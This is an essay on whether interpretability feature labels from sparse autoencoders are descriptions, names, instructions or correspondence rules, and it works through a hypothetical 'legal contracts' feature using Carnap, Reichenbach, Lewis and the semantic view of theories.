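# The status of interpretability labels: descriptive claims, conventions or correspondence rules

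## What a feature label is and four ways to read it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the inner workings of neural networks produce their behaviour. The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in the field often label the components of language models. To label a component, someone looks at the texts on which it is active and attaches a few words to it, such as "legal contracts" or "Arabic script". In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a second language model to produce millions of these labels.

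A feature label looks like a description, but it could also be just a name, advice on how to use the component, or a rule that connects a technical vocabulary to an ordinary one. The choice matters to anyone who relies on a label because it determines what would show that the label is wrong. Understanding these options requires knowing what kind of thing the label applies to, and that takes a little arithmetic.

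### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and position. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Towards Monosemanticity*, each list had 512 numbers, one per neuron.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. If that is right, researchers should look for these combinations, each of which is a direction.

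A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow (a vector) in that space. To measure an activation h along a direction w, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum, written w·h, is large when h has a large component along w. Researchers can also change h by adding a multiple of w to it while the network runs, which they call steering.

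### Sparse autoencoders

A space of 512 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and most of them are of no interest. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model in order to pick out a limited set. It has two halves. The encoder computes one number for each candidate direction:

f = ReLU(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a fixed number that acts as a threshold when it is negative, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation as a weighted sum:

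h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, each f is the number the encoder computed for it, and c is a constant. (Bricken and colleagues subtract c from h before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different b.) Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the real one and penalises activity in the encoder, so only a few f's are nonzero for any given token. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used, a few dozen out of as many as 131,000 were active at a time.

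A feature is one such direction together with the rule for when it is active. A trained SAE's dictionary is its full set of features. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. For the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

Suppose, for example, that activations are only three numbers long and that a feature D has weights w = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = −1. At the word "lessee" in a tenancy agreement, the network computes h = (2, 1, 0). Then w·h = 1.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.2, and adding b gives D an activation of 1.2. At a word in a cake recipe, the network computes h = (0.5, 0.5, 3). Then w·h = 0.7, adding b gives −0.3, and ReLU turns this into zero, so D is inactive. If D's decoder direction is also (0.8, 0.6, 0), then D contributes 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.96, 0.72, 0) to the rebuilt activation at "lessee". The constant and the other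 active features have to supply the remaining (1.04, 0.28, 0).

None of this guarantees that D picks out anything a person would recognise. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, which is separate from recovering a particular hidden structure. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, but they found similar features in two separately trained models and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

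### How a feature gets its label

D is a row of numbers. To label it, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records where D is active, and collects the passages on which it is most active, called its top contexts. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes down what they have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the collecting step MaxAct and describes it as the most straightforward way to explain a feature. MaxAct relies on sparsity, because a feature that is rarely active should respond to one particular pattern, and a few strong examples should be enough to identify that pattern.

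Paulo and colleagues' version shows how much the procedure depends on its designer's choices. They ran their SAEs over a sample of 10 million tokens. For each feature, they drew 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, listed how strong the activity was, and gave this material to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta. They instructed it to write a short and concise description without listing alternative interpretations, and said it need not mention uninformative examples. Every feature therefore received a single, fairly confident phrase, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. Some features provided little evidence for a description. In the largest dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, 15% of features on average were never active in the 10 million tokens.

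The choice of passages can change the label. One of Paulo and colleagues' features got a label about buffers (things that separate or protect) when it was judged by its top contexts alone. When they sampled from the whole range of the feature's activity, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The top contexts were plainly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles. Later teams have settled on various compromises. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activity range. The prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) asks for one general pattern in at most 30 words, and the description then stays fixed while a judge tests it. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space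 Gradient Descent* (2025) explores a quite different method, in which a language model only judges how well candidate wordings match the recorded activity, and an optimisation procedure searches for the best match.

At the end of any of these procedures, the label goes into a catalogue next to the feature's number, and the network is unchanged. The SAE learned D from unlabelled activations, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists as an advantage of the method. The formula for D's activation contains weights and a threshold but no words, so replacing "legal contracts" with "sea shanties" in the catalogue would leave D's activation at "lessee" at 1.2.

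The online essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* makes this point about models that people build by hand. A causal diagram with nodes called "rain" and "sprinkler" seems easy to understand, but the mathematics would be the same if the nodes had random strings for names. The essay calls such names decorative and warns that they lead people to think they know what a node means. It says the job of interpretability is to connect the symbols inside a model to things outside it, and that writing "tree" on a node does not show that the node tracks trees. A label can still affect a network's output indirectly, as when an engineer searches the catalogue for "contracts", finds D and steers along it.

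### The thing inside and the thing it is about

The word "feature" has a second meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. In ordinary English, a feature of a text is a property the text has, such as being in French. Interpretability researchers use the word that way too, often within a page of using it for an internal direction. In a footnote, Paulo and colleagues define a feature as a dimension of the SAE, but in their prompt to the model that scores their labels, they refer to "a certain feature of text" and give male pronouns as an example. Two surveys from 2024 each adopt one of the meanings. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations.

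Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is the external thing or condition it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. Williams drew the same distinction in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, with examples from well-known papers. Olah and colleagues, writing about image classifiers in 2020, used "feature" in both senses. They described features as "connected by weights", which makes them parts of a network, and elsewhere mentioned "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mostly uses "feature" to mean a property of the input.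 It considers three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the last without committing to it.

Some recent work defines its terms to separate a feature from what it is about. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature" for a number that the network or SAE computes and "concept" for a characteristic that one can state in words, and calls a feature interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses "latent" for a feature the SAE has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature in purely geometric terms, so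 further evidence is needed to determine whether a given feature means something. The safest habit is to use "feature" for the vehicle and "concept" or "content" for whatever it may be about.

D, its content and its label are three separate things. D itself is the vehicle, with its weights, threshold and direction. Its content, if it has one, is contracts. Its label is the words "legal contracts", which come from outside D. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the verbal explanation is a further function that takes the SAE's output and returns a description. D might have no content and have been given a label only because its top contexts happened to look alike, or it might have a content that the label describes poorly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a one-to-one pairing of units and concepts as the ideal, but two features might jointly represent contracts, or D might respond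 to both contracts and wedding vows.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions that D would have to meet to have contracts as its content. D must be active when the model processes instances of the concept, and removing or altering D must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. The labelling procedure measures only D's activity.

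### Four readings of one label

Suppose that D's top contexts come from leases, employment contracts and terms of sale, and that a language model has labelled them "legal contracts". A researcher later tests new text and finds that D is just as active on statutes, which are legal texts but not contracts. The label can be read in at least four ways, and whether it was mistaken depends on the reading. This classification is an analysis, not an established position. Interpretability researchers do not appear to have applied the theory of correspondence rules, from which the last reading comes, to feature labels. The readings are not mutually exclusive, since two people can use the same label differently and one person can use it in several ways.

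The most natural reading is that the label describes D. It then asserts something, and the statutes count against it. "Legal contracts" was too narrow, and "legal documents" would have been nearer the truth. Researchers often talk this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior", and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) has a category for incorrect labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a feature whose label looks wrong in just this sense. (The two words share their first four letters, so a label about spelling might have done better.)

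It is less clear what the description asserts. According to Joshi and colleagues, people take an automatic label to mean that the feature corresponds to the concept the label names, whereas the usual evidence supports the claim that the label predicts when the feature is active on fresh text. For D, either claim can be false while the other is true. "D is active on contracts and seldom on anything else" is false if D is often active on statutes. "The model uses D to represent contracts" could be false even if D were active on every contract and nothing else, because the model might not use D when it processes contracts.

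Anyone who labels a feature also has to say how much error is tolerable. For example, Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature was active, but the share ranged from 25% where the activity was faint to 98% where it was strong. The label "Arabic script" seems true of the strong activity and doubtful of the faint, and a reader can't tell from the label which of them it covers.

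On another reading, "legal contracts" is simply what people call D. Bricken and colleagues refer to their Arabic script feature as A/1/3450, a code that gives the model, the training run and the feature's place in the dictionary. A verbal label does the same job but is easier to remember. It is a convention, since the facts about D allowed any number of names and this one stays in use because the people who work with D share it. The statutes then don't refute the label, just as the name "guinea pig" isn't refuted by the fact that the animal is not a pig. They may be a reason to choose a less misleading name. A researcher can still misuse the label by writing "the legal contracts feature" and meaning another feature in the dictionary. If a catalogue gives two features the same label, the fault is different, because the label no longer identifies a single feature.

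The label can also be an instruction to treat the text as a contract when D is active. Bricken and colleagues say a good set of features would make it possible to monitor a network for the activity of a particular feature, and a company might use D this way to send passages to its lawyers. People can follow or break an instruction, but it isn't true or false. The plainest mistake is to break it, as a clerk would by seeing D at 1.2 and not forwarding the passage. The instruction can also be a bad one. If D is active on statutes, the lawyers will get some statutes they don't need to see. If reading these takes little time, the company may well keep the instruction anyway, though it would be odd to keep a description it had found to be false. Williams and colleagues take a related attitude to the parts into which researchers divide a network, though they don't discuss the labels people give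 those parts. They judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how closely it mirrors a "real" structure.

The remaining reading treats the label as a correspondence rule, which in the philosophy of science is a sentence that connects a theory to its evidence by using both a technical term of the theory and a word people already understood before it. Here the technical term is "D", which is defined by weights and a threshold without mentioning any legal concepts, and the ordinary word is "contract". The label is then short for something like "where D's activation is above 1, the text is normally part of a contract", and people can use it to draw conclusions about documents from statements about D, and vice versa.

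Researchers use such a rule together with everything else they hold about D, so a mistake shows up as a conflict somewhere in the whole set. D's activity on statutes is one such conflict, and researchers could resolve it in several ways. They could rewrite the rule to cover legal documents, raise the threshold if the statutes turn out to lie just above it, or keep the rule and attribute the activity to a defect in the SAE. Two rules for D can also conflict with each other. If a second rule were that steering along D makes the model write contract clauses, and steering produced recipes, the label would link D to contracts in what the model reads but not in what it writes. A rule can also fail before anyone consults the evidence. "D is active whenever feature 88 is active" may be true, but it contains no ordinary word, so it connects D to nothing outside the dictionary.

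## Correspondence rules in the received view of theories

Rudolf Carnap, Hans Reichenbach, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel developed the idea of a correspondence rule between the 1920s and the 1960s to work out exactly how an abstract theory connects with what people can see and measure. Their account of theories became so standard that critics named it the received view. The four philosophers disagreed about whether a correspondence rule can be false. Carnap gave several answers, and in his last he split a theory into a part that makes claims and a part that only assigns names.

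### Three kinds of sentence

On the received view, the language of a science contains logical terms such as "and" and "every", observation terms such as "blue" and "warmer than", and theoretical terms such as "molecule" and "electric charge". Theoretical sentences, which include the laws, contain only theoretical and logical terms. Observation sentences contain only observation and logical terms. Correspondence sentences contain both theoretical and observation terms. A theory consists of its theoretical and correspondence sentences, and scientists test it against observation sentences.

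The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) illustrates correspondence rules with the gas law PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. Without such rules, the law only relates letters. One rule ties V to the volume of a glass cube, which an experimenter finds by measuring its edges. Another ties T to the reading of a reliable thermometer attached to the cube. With a similar rule tying P to a pressure gauge, the law yields predictions. If the sealed cube starts at 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals and is heated to 330 kelvin, the gauge should show 110 kilopascals, because V, n and R stay the same and P rises in proportion to T.

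If the gauge shows 104, something is wrong, but the experimenter can choose what to blame. The gas may not obey the law exactly, the thermometer rule may fail in these conditions, or the cube may leak. Carnap accepted this, and by 1934 he held that a test applies to the whole system of physics and not to a single hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* recounts.

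A theory without correspondence rules can be precise. The logician Hans Hermes defined mass ratio in pure logical notation but gave no rule connecting his "mass" with the mass of any actual body. A dictionary of unlabelled features is in much the same position, since its equations don't connect any feature with a subject such as contracts.

Carnap also allowed rules that hold only with a certain probability, such as 0.8, so a rule like "where D's activation is above 1, the text is probably a contract" would have been acceptable to him in form. What status it would have had is harder to say. Norman Campbell called such rules a dictionary, Reichenbach called them coordinative definitions, Hempel called them bridge principles, and later writers called them bridge laws. People lay definitions down and find laws out, so the names already hint at a disagreement. (Frederick Suppe later complained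 that the one idea covered several quite different relations.)

### Choosing a measuring rod

If reading a thermometer were the only way to say what a temperature is, the thermometer rule could not be false, because there would be nothing for the reading to be wrong about. Reichenbach thought that every physical theory needs some rules like this. He called them coordinative definitions because they coordinate a term of the theory with a "piece of reality".

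His standard example is length. Suppose a community picks one metal bar and calls its length a metre. This choice is neither true nor false, since another bar would have done as well. But once the community has chosen, whether a table is two metres long is a question of fact, which anyone can settle by laying the bar along the table.

Reichenbach saw that measuring with the bar also requires a less obvious convention. To compare tables in two cities, someone has to carry the bar from one to the other and assume that it keeps its length on the way. Checking it against a second bar doesn't help, because the second bar has made the same journey and may have changed in the same proportion. So people have to stipulate that the bar keeps its length. But they can discover that two bars that match in one city still match in the other, even if they travelled by different routes. If they didn't match,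 the stipulation would be of little use, because the result of a measurement would depend on which bar people chose and how it travelled.

A researcher could treat a label in this way by coining a word, such as "D-text" for any passage on which D's activation is above 1. Nobody can refute this definition, and the number of D-texts in an archive is then a matter of fact. A statute counts as a D-text if D's activation on it is above 1. But lawyers used the phrase "legal contracts" long before anyone trained the network, and a statute is not a contract, however active D is on it.

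### Two tests for one word

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap began with words that resist ordinary definition, such as "soluble in water." If this means "dissolves whenever someone puts it in water," then a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water counts as soluble, because in the logic Carnap used, "whenever A, B" is true if A never happens.

Feature labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose we define an Arabic feature as one that is active only when the text is Arabic. A feature that is never active meets this definition, and it would also meet a similar definition for contracts or any other subject. Paulo and colleagues found many features that were never active in their sample of text.

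Carnap's remedy was to put the test condition first. If someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Write Q₁ for being in water, Q₂ for dissolving and Q₃ for being soluble:

Q₁ → (Q₃ ↔ Q₂)

Carnap called this a bilateral reduction sentence. It leaves undecided whether the match is soluble. Scientists can settle more cases by adding laws. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. By this law, the match is insoluble, because other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve. He held that people discover these laws by experiment in cases where the word already applies, and then decide to use them in cases where it did not.

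If a reduction sentence first gives "soluble" its meaning, then whoever adopts the sentence claims nothing about the world. Carnap called the statement "not an assertion but a convention".

A term with two separate tests is another matter. Suppose that someone introduces Q₃ with this pair of sentences:

(R₁) Q₁ → (Q₂ → Q₃)

(R₂) Q₄ → (Q₅ → not-Q₃)

Here Q₁ and Q₄ are conditions that an experimenter sets up, and Q₂ and Q₅ are possible results. Imagine a thing that has Q₁, Q₂, Q₄ and Q₅ all at once. By R₁, since it has Q₁ and Q₂, it has Q₃. By R₂, since it has Q₄ and Q₅, it lacks Q₃. Nothing can both have and lack Q₃, so anyone who accepts R₁ and R₂ must also accept this:

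not (Q₁ and Q₂ and Q₄ and Q₅)

The resulting sentence no longer contains the new term. It concerns only the conditions and results of experiments, and in general an experiment can refute it. A bilateral reduction sentence has no such refutable consequence, because it is the special case in which Q₄ is Q₁ and Q₅ is not-Q₂. The consequence is then only that nothing both dissolves and fails to dissolve in the same test, which is true whatever happens.

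Carnap's example from physics is electric current. A physicist can measure its intensity by the heat in the conductor, by the movement of a magnetic needle, or by the amount of silver the current separates out of a solution. Each method could serve on its own as a convention for using the words "intensity of current". Together they imply that whenever the needle moves a given distance, a corresponding amount of silver separates out per minute. That sentence doesn't mention current, and it could have turned out false.

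Two tests for one label can also imply an empirical claim. Suppose a researcher coins the term "contract feature" and gives it two tests. Under the reading test, a feature is a contract feature if, when she runs it over a fixed collection of documents (Q₁), at least 90% of the passages on which it is active are contracts (Q₂). Under the writing test, it is not a contract feature if, when she steers along it while the model writes (Q₄), no contract clauses appear (Q₅). Even if she intends both tests as stipulations about her own term, together they imply that no feature passes the reading test and fails the writing test. A feature that is active only on leases but produces recipes when steered would refute this claim. She would then have to drop one of the tests or limit the cases to which one applies.

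Carnap may have underestimated how much even a single test commits its user to. His sentence about solubility applies at any time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on his work derives a factual consequence from this. If a thing dissolves in water once, it is soluble, so it must dissolve every other time someone puts it in water. Similarly, a researcher who applies the reading test to more than one sample of text is committed to the samples agreeing. But samples can disagree. For example, a wider sample for Paulo and colleagues' "buffers" feature also included Buffy.

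### Meaning and fact in the same postulates

By the 1950s Carnap had come to think that the terms of advanced physics were usually too loosely connected to observation even for reduction sentences. In a lecture of 1959, which Psillos (2000) published in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, he described their interpretation as partial. Instructions for building and reading a thermometer give the word "temperature" some of its meaning. But an ordinary thermometer works only within a limited range, and physicists need different methods for very high and very low temperatures. Even the whole set of correspondence rules is not enough to interpret the term without the laws that connect temperature with other quantities. The interpretation also stays open, because physicists may later add new laws and methods.

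Because the same postulates give theoretical terms their meaning and give people information about the world, Hempel found it hard to see how anyone could separate the sentences that are true because of what the words mean from those that are true because of the facts. In *Theoretical Terms and Partial Definitions* (1965), Winnie discussed the difficulty of telling partial definitions from empirical postulates and sketched a reconstruction to explain what is definitional about a partial definition. In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), Papineau still described the main puzzle about theoretical definitions as being that nothing seems to decide which assumptions contribute to them.

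The same puzzle can arise with features. Suppose the people who use a catalogue believe that contract features are active on leases, employment contracts and terms of sale. Then they find a feature that is active on the first two but never on terms of sale. They could say that it isn't a contract feature, or that they were wrong to believe all contract features are active on terms of sale. If nobody said which of the original beliefs were part of the definition, neither answer is wrong.

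Hempel and the philosopher W. V. Quine concluded that there was no point in distinguishing sentences true by meaning from factual claims, since scientists may give up any sentence of a theory when the evidence conflicts with it. Psillos argues that this misses Carnap's point. Carnap drew the distinction within one language at a time, and scientists who replace the language can draw it afresh. He never claimed that nobody may give up a sentence true by meaning. People revise conventions too, so if the editor of a catalogue changes "legal contracts" to "legal documents", the change alone doesn't show that the old label made a factual claim.

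### The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence

In the 1959 lecture, Carnap announced a solution that relied on a device Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had described in 1929. Carnap had at first presented the idea as his own, and then credited Bohnert, a student who remembered having had it earlier. Later, after reading a paper by Hempel, Carnap checked his copy of Ramsey's book and found that he had once underlined the passage.

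Take a very small theory: temperature is a quantity that rises when the column of a thermometer rises, and that is proportional to the gauge reading on a sealed cube of gas. To form the Ramsey sentence, replace the theoretical term with "some quantity". There is some quantity that rises when the column rises and that is proportional to the gauge reading. The word "temperature" has gone, but the claim about columns and gauges remains. If we write Th(t) for a theory that uses the theoretical term t, the two sentences in Carnap's solution are these:

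Ramsey sentence: there is an x such that Th(x)

Carnap sentence: if there is an x such that Th(x), then Th(t)

(A real theory has many theoretical terms, and each gets its own variable.) Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are equivalent to the theory. Th(t) follows from the two sentences. Conversely, if Th(t) is true, then t satisfies Th, so the Ramsey sentence is true. The Carnap sentence is also true, because its "then" part is Th(t).

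Carnap took the Ramsey sentence to be the theory's factual part because it entails every purely observational conclusion that the theory entails. An experiment that counts against the theory therefore also counts against the Ramsey sentence.

The Carnap sentence, on the other hand, has no observational consequences apart from logical truths. If we haven't yet decided what t refers to, we can always choose a reference that makes the sentence true. If something plays the role that the theory describes, we can let t refer to that thing. If nothing does, the "if" part is false, so the whole sentence is true whatever t refers to. No observation therefore counts against it. Carnap treated it as a postulate about meaning, on which the theory's terms name whatever plays the roles, if anything does. Winnie later showed that these properties alone don't single out Carnap's way of dividing a theory,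 but that adding one further condition does.

The argument assumes that we are free to choose what t refers to. In the standard semantics of logic, however, t already has a reference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) points out, the Ramsey sentence can then be true and the theory false, because something plays the role but t refers to something else. In that case the Carnap sentence is false. Since the facts can make it false, it is not a mere convention.

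Carnap had the materials for a reply in the same lecture. He borrowed the mathematician David Hilbert's ε operator, which stands for some unspecified thing that satisfies a condition, if there is one. If we define t as εx Th(x), meaning "some x such that Th(x)", the Carnap sentence follows from the definition. The reply works as long as t has no reference before the theory provides one.

### The split applied to feature D

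Suppose that the theory behind the label "legal contracts" makes two claims about D. D's activation is above 1 on most contracts and on little else, and steering along D makes the model write contract clauses. The Ramsey sentence is that some feature in the dictionary plays both of these roles. This is a factual claim about the network, and researchers could check it by testing the features one at a time. (It matters that the claim is about the features of one dictionary. If any function of the activations would do, the claim might be nearly empty, which is an old objection of Max Newman's to sentences of this type.)

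The corresponding Carnap sentence is "if some feature plays both roles, D does". Whether it is a convention depends on what "D" means. So far, "D" has meant the feature with certain weights and a certain threshold. On that meaning, feature 88 could play both roles while D responds to contracts but steers the model towards recipes. These facts about the network would make the Carnap sentence false. The objection from standard semantics therefore clearly applies to "D", though philosophers may argue about whether it applies to "electron".

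To get a convention, the researcher has to introduce a new name, such as K for whichever feature plays both roles. The sentence "If some feature plays both roles, K does" cannot be refuted, because it only explains how to use the name K. But when the researcher writes "legal contracts" beside D's number in the catalogue, she is in effect claiming that K is D, which is another factual claim.

| Features that play both roles | "Some feature plays both roles" | "If some feature does, D does" | What K names, on Carnap's account | What K names, on Lewis's account |
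|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | True | Left open | Nothing |
| 88 only | True | False | 88 | 88 |
| D only | True | True | D | D |
| D and 88 | True | True | One of the two, unspecified | Nothing |

The last column follows David Lewis, whose *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) builds on Carnap's work. Lewis required a theory to single out exactly one thing for each of its terms. He thought that if two things play a role equally well, there is no principled way to choose between them, and it is better to admit that the term names nothing. Carnap wanted to leave such cases open so that physicists could narrow the reference later by adding postulates. The disagreement matters less for features than for electrons, because a researcher who finds that both D and 88 play the roles can refer to each by its number, or add a third role that only one of them plays.

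Lewis's account also changes the status of the claim that K is D. Nagel used correspondence rules to link two theories, as when physicists connect temperature in thermodynamics with the mean kinetic energy of molecules in statistical mechanics. On the usual view, physicists had to adopt such a link as an additional law. Lewis replied that it may follow from what they already accept. If thermodynamics defines temperature by its role, and statistical mechanics shows that mean kinetic energy plays that role, then temperature is mean kinetic energy. In the same way, if the two roles define K and tests show that D alone plays them, it follows that K is D, and the label is a conclusion from the tests rather than a separate rule.

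### Which words came first

The received view was a response to a problem about things nobody can observe. Physicists know about electrons through their effects, so the rules that connect "electron" with those effects supply much of the word's meaning. But anyone with access to the network can compute D's activation at any token, to the limit of the computer's precision. This access is the main reason to doubt that a label is a correspondence rule in the original sense.

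The strength of this point depends on what "observable" means, and Carnap admitted that the word has no sharp boundary. Philosophers tend to reserve it for what people perceive without instruments or inference, while physicists also apply it to quantities they can measure fairly simply and directly, such as temperature. Carnap saw a continuum from direct perception to elaborate measurement, and thought that people choose where to draw the line. Critics still attacked the distinction between observable and unobservable. Grover Maxwell objected that, if instruments are not allowed, people who wear glasses don't observe what they see through them. Hilary Putnam pointed out that words for observable properties also apply to unobservable things, as when Newton attributed colours to light particles too small to see. D's activation is plainly observable in the physicists' sense, but not in the philosophers'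 narrow sense, because a researcher sees only figures on a screen.

Lewis and Hempel offered a way around this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theoretical terms, they counted a term as theoretical relative to a particular theory if that theory introduced it. The other terms are those that people already understood, whether or not they stand for anything observable. On this account "D" is theoretical because it is a new term, even though researchers can measure D exactly. A sentence that connects "D" to an old term such as "contract" has the form of a correspondence rule.

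The reply also suits the word "contract", which is not an observation term in Carnap's strict sense, since nobody can tell just by looking whether a letter of intent is a contract. Carnap required observation terms to have a complete meaning that simple methods could fix, whereas Lewis's old terms need only be words that people already understand, perhaps imperfectly. The technical term D is exact, so if D is active on a letter of intent, the uncertainty about whether the label fits comes from the vagueness of the word "contract".

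But the reply doesn't show that the label gives "D" any of its meaning, and supplying meaning was half the purpose of correspondence rules. "D" abbreviates a formula that contains only arithmetic and the network's activations. Researchers understood both before they read D's top contexts, so someone who has never seen the label can know exactly what D is.

In 1971, Joseph Sneed proposed that a term is theoretical relative to a theory if every method of finding out what it applies to relies on some law of that theory. Force is theoretical in Newtonian mechanics because every way of measuring it uses one of the laws of mechanics. Distance is not, because people can measure it without those laws. By this criterion, D's activation is not theoretical either, since a computer can calculate it without any hypothesis about what D stands for.

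The word "represents" is more like "force". Researchers can't read what D represents off a printout of the network, so they have to infer it. If they infer it from D's top contexts, they assume that what a feature responds to is a sign of what it represents. If they infer it from steering, they make a similar assumption about the feature's effects. So the received view fits "D represents contracts" much better than it fits "D". Carnap's result about pairs of tests also applies here. Researchers who assign such a label based on top contexts, and withdraw it if steering has the wrong effect, are committed to the factual claim about the network that whenever a feature's top contexts are enough for a label, steering along that feature will not have the wrong effect.

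## What the semantic view puts in place of correspondence rules

To use the thermometer rule for gases, an experimenter has to know what "temperature" means, wait for the reading to settle, trust whoever calibrated the instrument, and accept that heat from the gas makes the column rise. Suppe (1972), in *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, complained that the received view put all these different things under one heading and so hid how scientists connect theories with evidence. His *Theories, scientific* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists them as meaning relationships, experimental design, measurement and causal relationships. Schaffner, in *Correspondence Rules*, had already argued that theories have a meaning before anyone lays down such rules, and that scientists introduce the rules to explain and test. He analysed some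 of them as causal sequences, like the one that leads from the gas to the column.

The received view also makes correspondence rules part of the theory, so, taken strictly, it implies that a physicist who invents a better thermometer has replaced the theory of gases with a new one. Frederick Suppe (1989), in *The Semantic Conception of Theories and Scientific Realism*, objected that scientists don't count theories this way. Patrick Suppes (2006) observed, conversely, that physicists kept essentially the same methods of observation and measurement when they moved from classical physics to special relativity. Theories and methods of measurement can therefore change independently.

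The received view still has defenders, including Sebastian Lutz, who argues that many criticisms of it rely on misrepresentations. Carnap expected physicists to keep adding ways to measure temperature, and he could have agreed that each addition made a slightly different theory without thinking the change important. Suppe's complaint has more force when an experiment goes wrong. If a badly calibrated thermometer gives a reading that conflicts with the gas law, the physicist should repair the thermometer, but on the received view she has to change a correspondence rule and therefore the theory.

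A feature label is a similar mixture. The label "legal contracts" depends on what counts as a contract, which texts the researcher ran through the model, how she recorded D's activity and, if she also tried steering, what D causes.

### Theories as families of models

Suppe's alternative was a version of the semantic view. The logician Evert Beth began to develop this view in the late 1940s, and Suppes, Bas van Fraassen and Ronald Giere developed different versions of it. On this view, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, called models, and the sentences in a textbook only describe it. The name comes from formal semantics, the part of logic that studies what sentences refer to and what makes them true. One motive for the view is that people can state the same theory in many ways. If a theory were just a set of sentences, replacing "If p, then q" with the logically equivalent "not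 p, or q" would produce a new theory.

In logic, a model is a structure that makes certain sentences true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats van Fraassen's example of three geometric axioms: any two points share exactly one line, any two lines share exactly one point, and there are four points of which no three lie on one line. All three are true of a figure with seven points and seven lines, so the figure is a model of the axioms. The figure itself isn't a claim, so it can't be true or false.

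For physical theories, van Fraassen preferred to describe models as state spaces. A state space has one dimension for each quantity in the theory, and each point in it is a possible state of a system. For a fixed amount of gas, the dimensions are pressure, volume and temperature, and the gas law allows only the points where PV = nRT. Heating the gas in a sealed, rigid container moves its state along a line in the space. The gas law is a law of coexistence because it limits which values can occur together. Laws of succession, such as Newton's laws of motion, determine how a system moves from one state to the next.

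### From models to measurements

A state space, like the seven-point figure, is not in itself about anything in the world, so the semantic view needs an account of how people apply the state space to gases. Suppes put several kinds of model between the theory and the laboratory. Models of the theory, such as the permitted points in the gas's state space, are at the top. Models of the experiment are below them and cover, for example, how often to heat the cube and at which temperatures to read the gauge.

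Models of the data are at a lower level still. The raw record might be forty gauge readings, including a few taken while someone was leaning on the bench. The experimenter discards the bad readings, estimates a slope from the rest, and tests how well a straight line fits them. The fitted line is her model of the data, and she compares it with the line in the state space. Suppes thought philosophers had neglected how much abstraction it takes to get from the details of an experiment to data in this form.

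Suppe pointed out that this step is partly counterfactual. When a milk bottle falls through air, the data that a physicist compares with Newtonian mechanics describe how it would have fallen in a vacuum with all its mass at a single point. She gets these data by measuring the actual fall and correcting the measurements, then calculates predictions from them. If a prediction fails because she used the wrong correction for air resistance, she doesn't have to change the theory.

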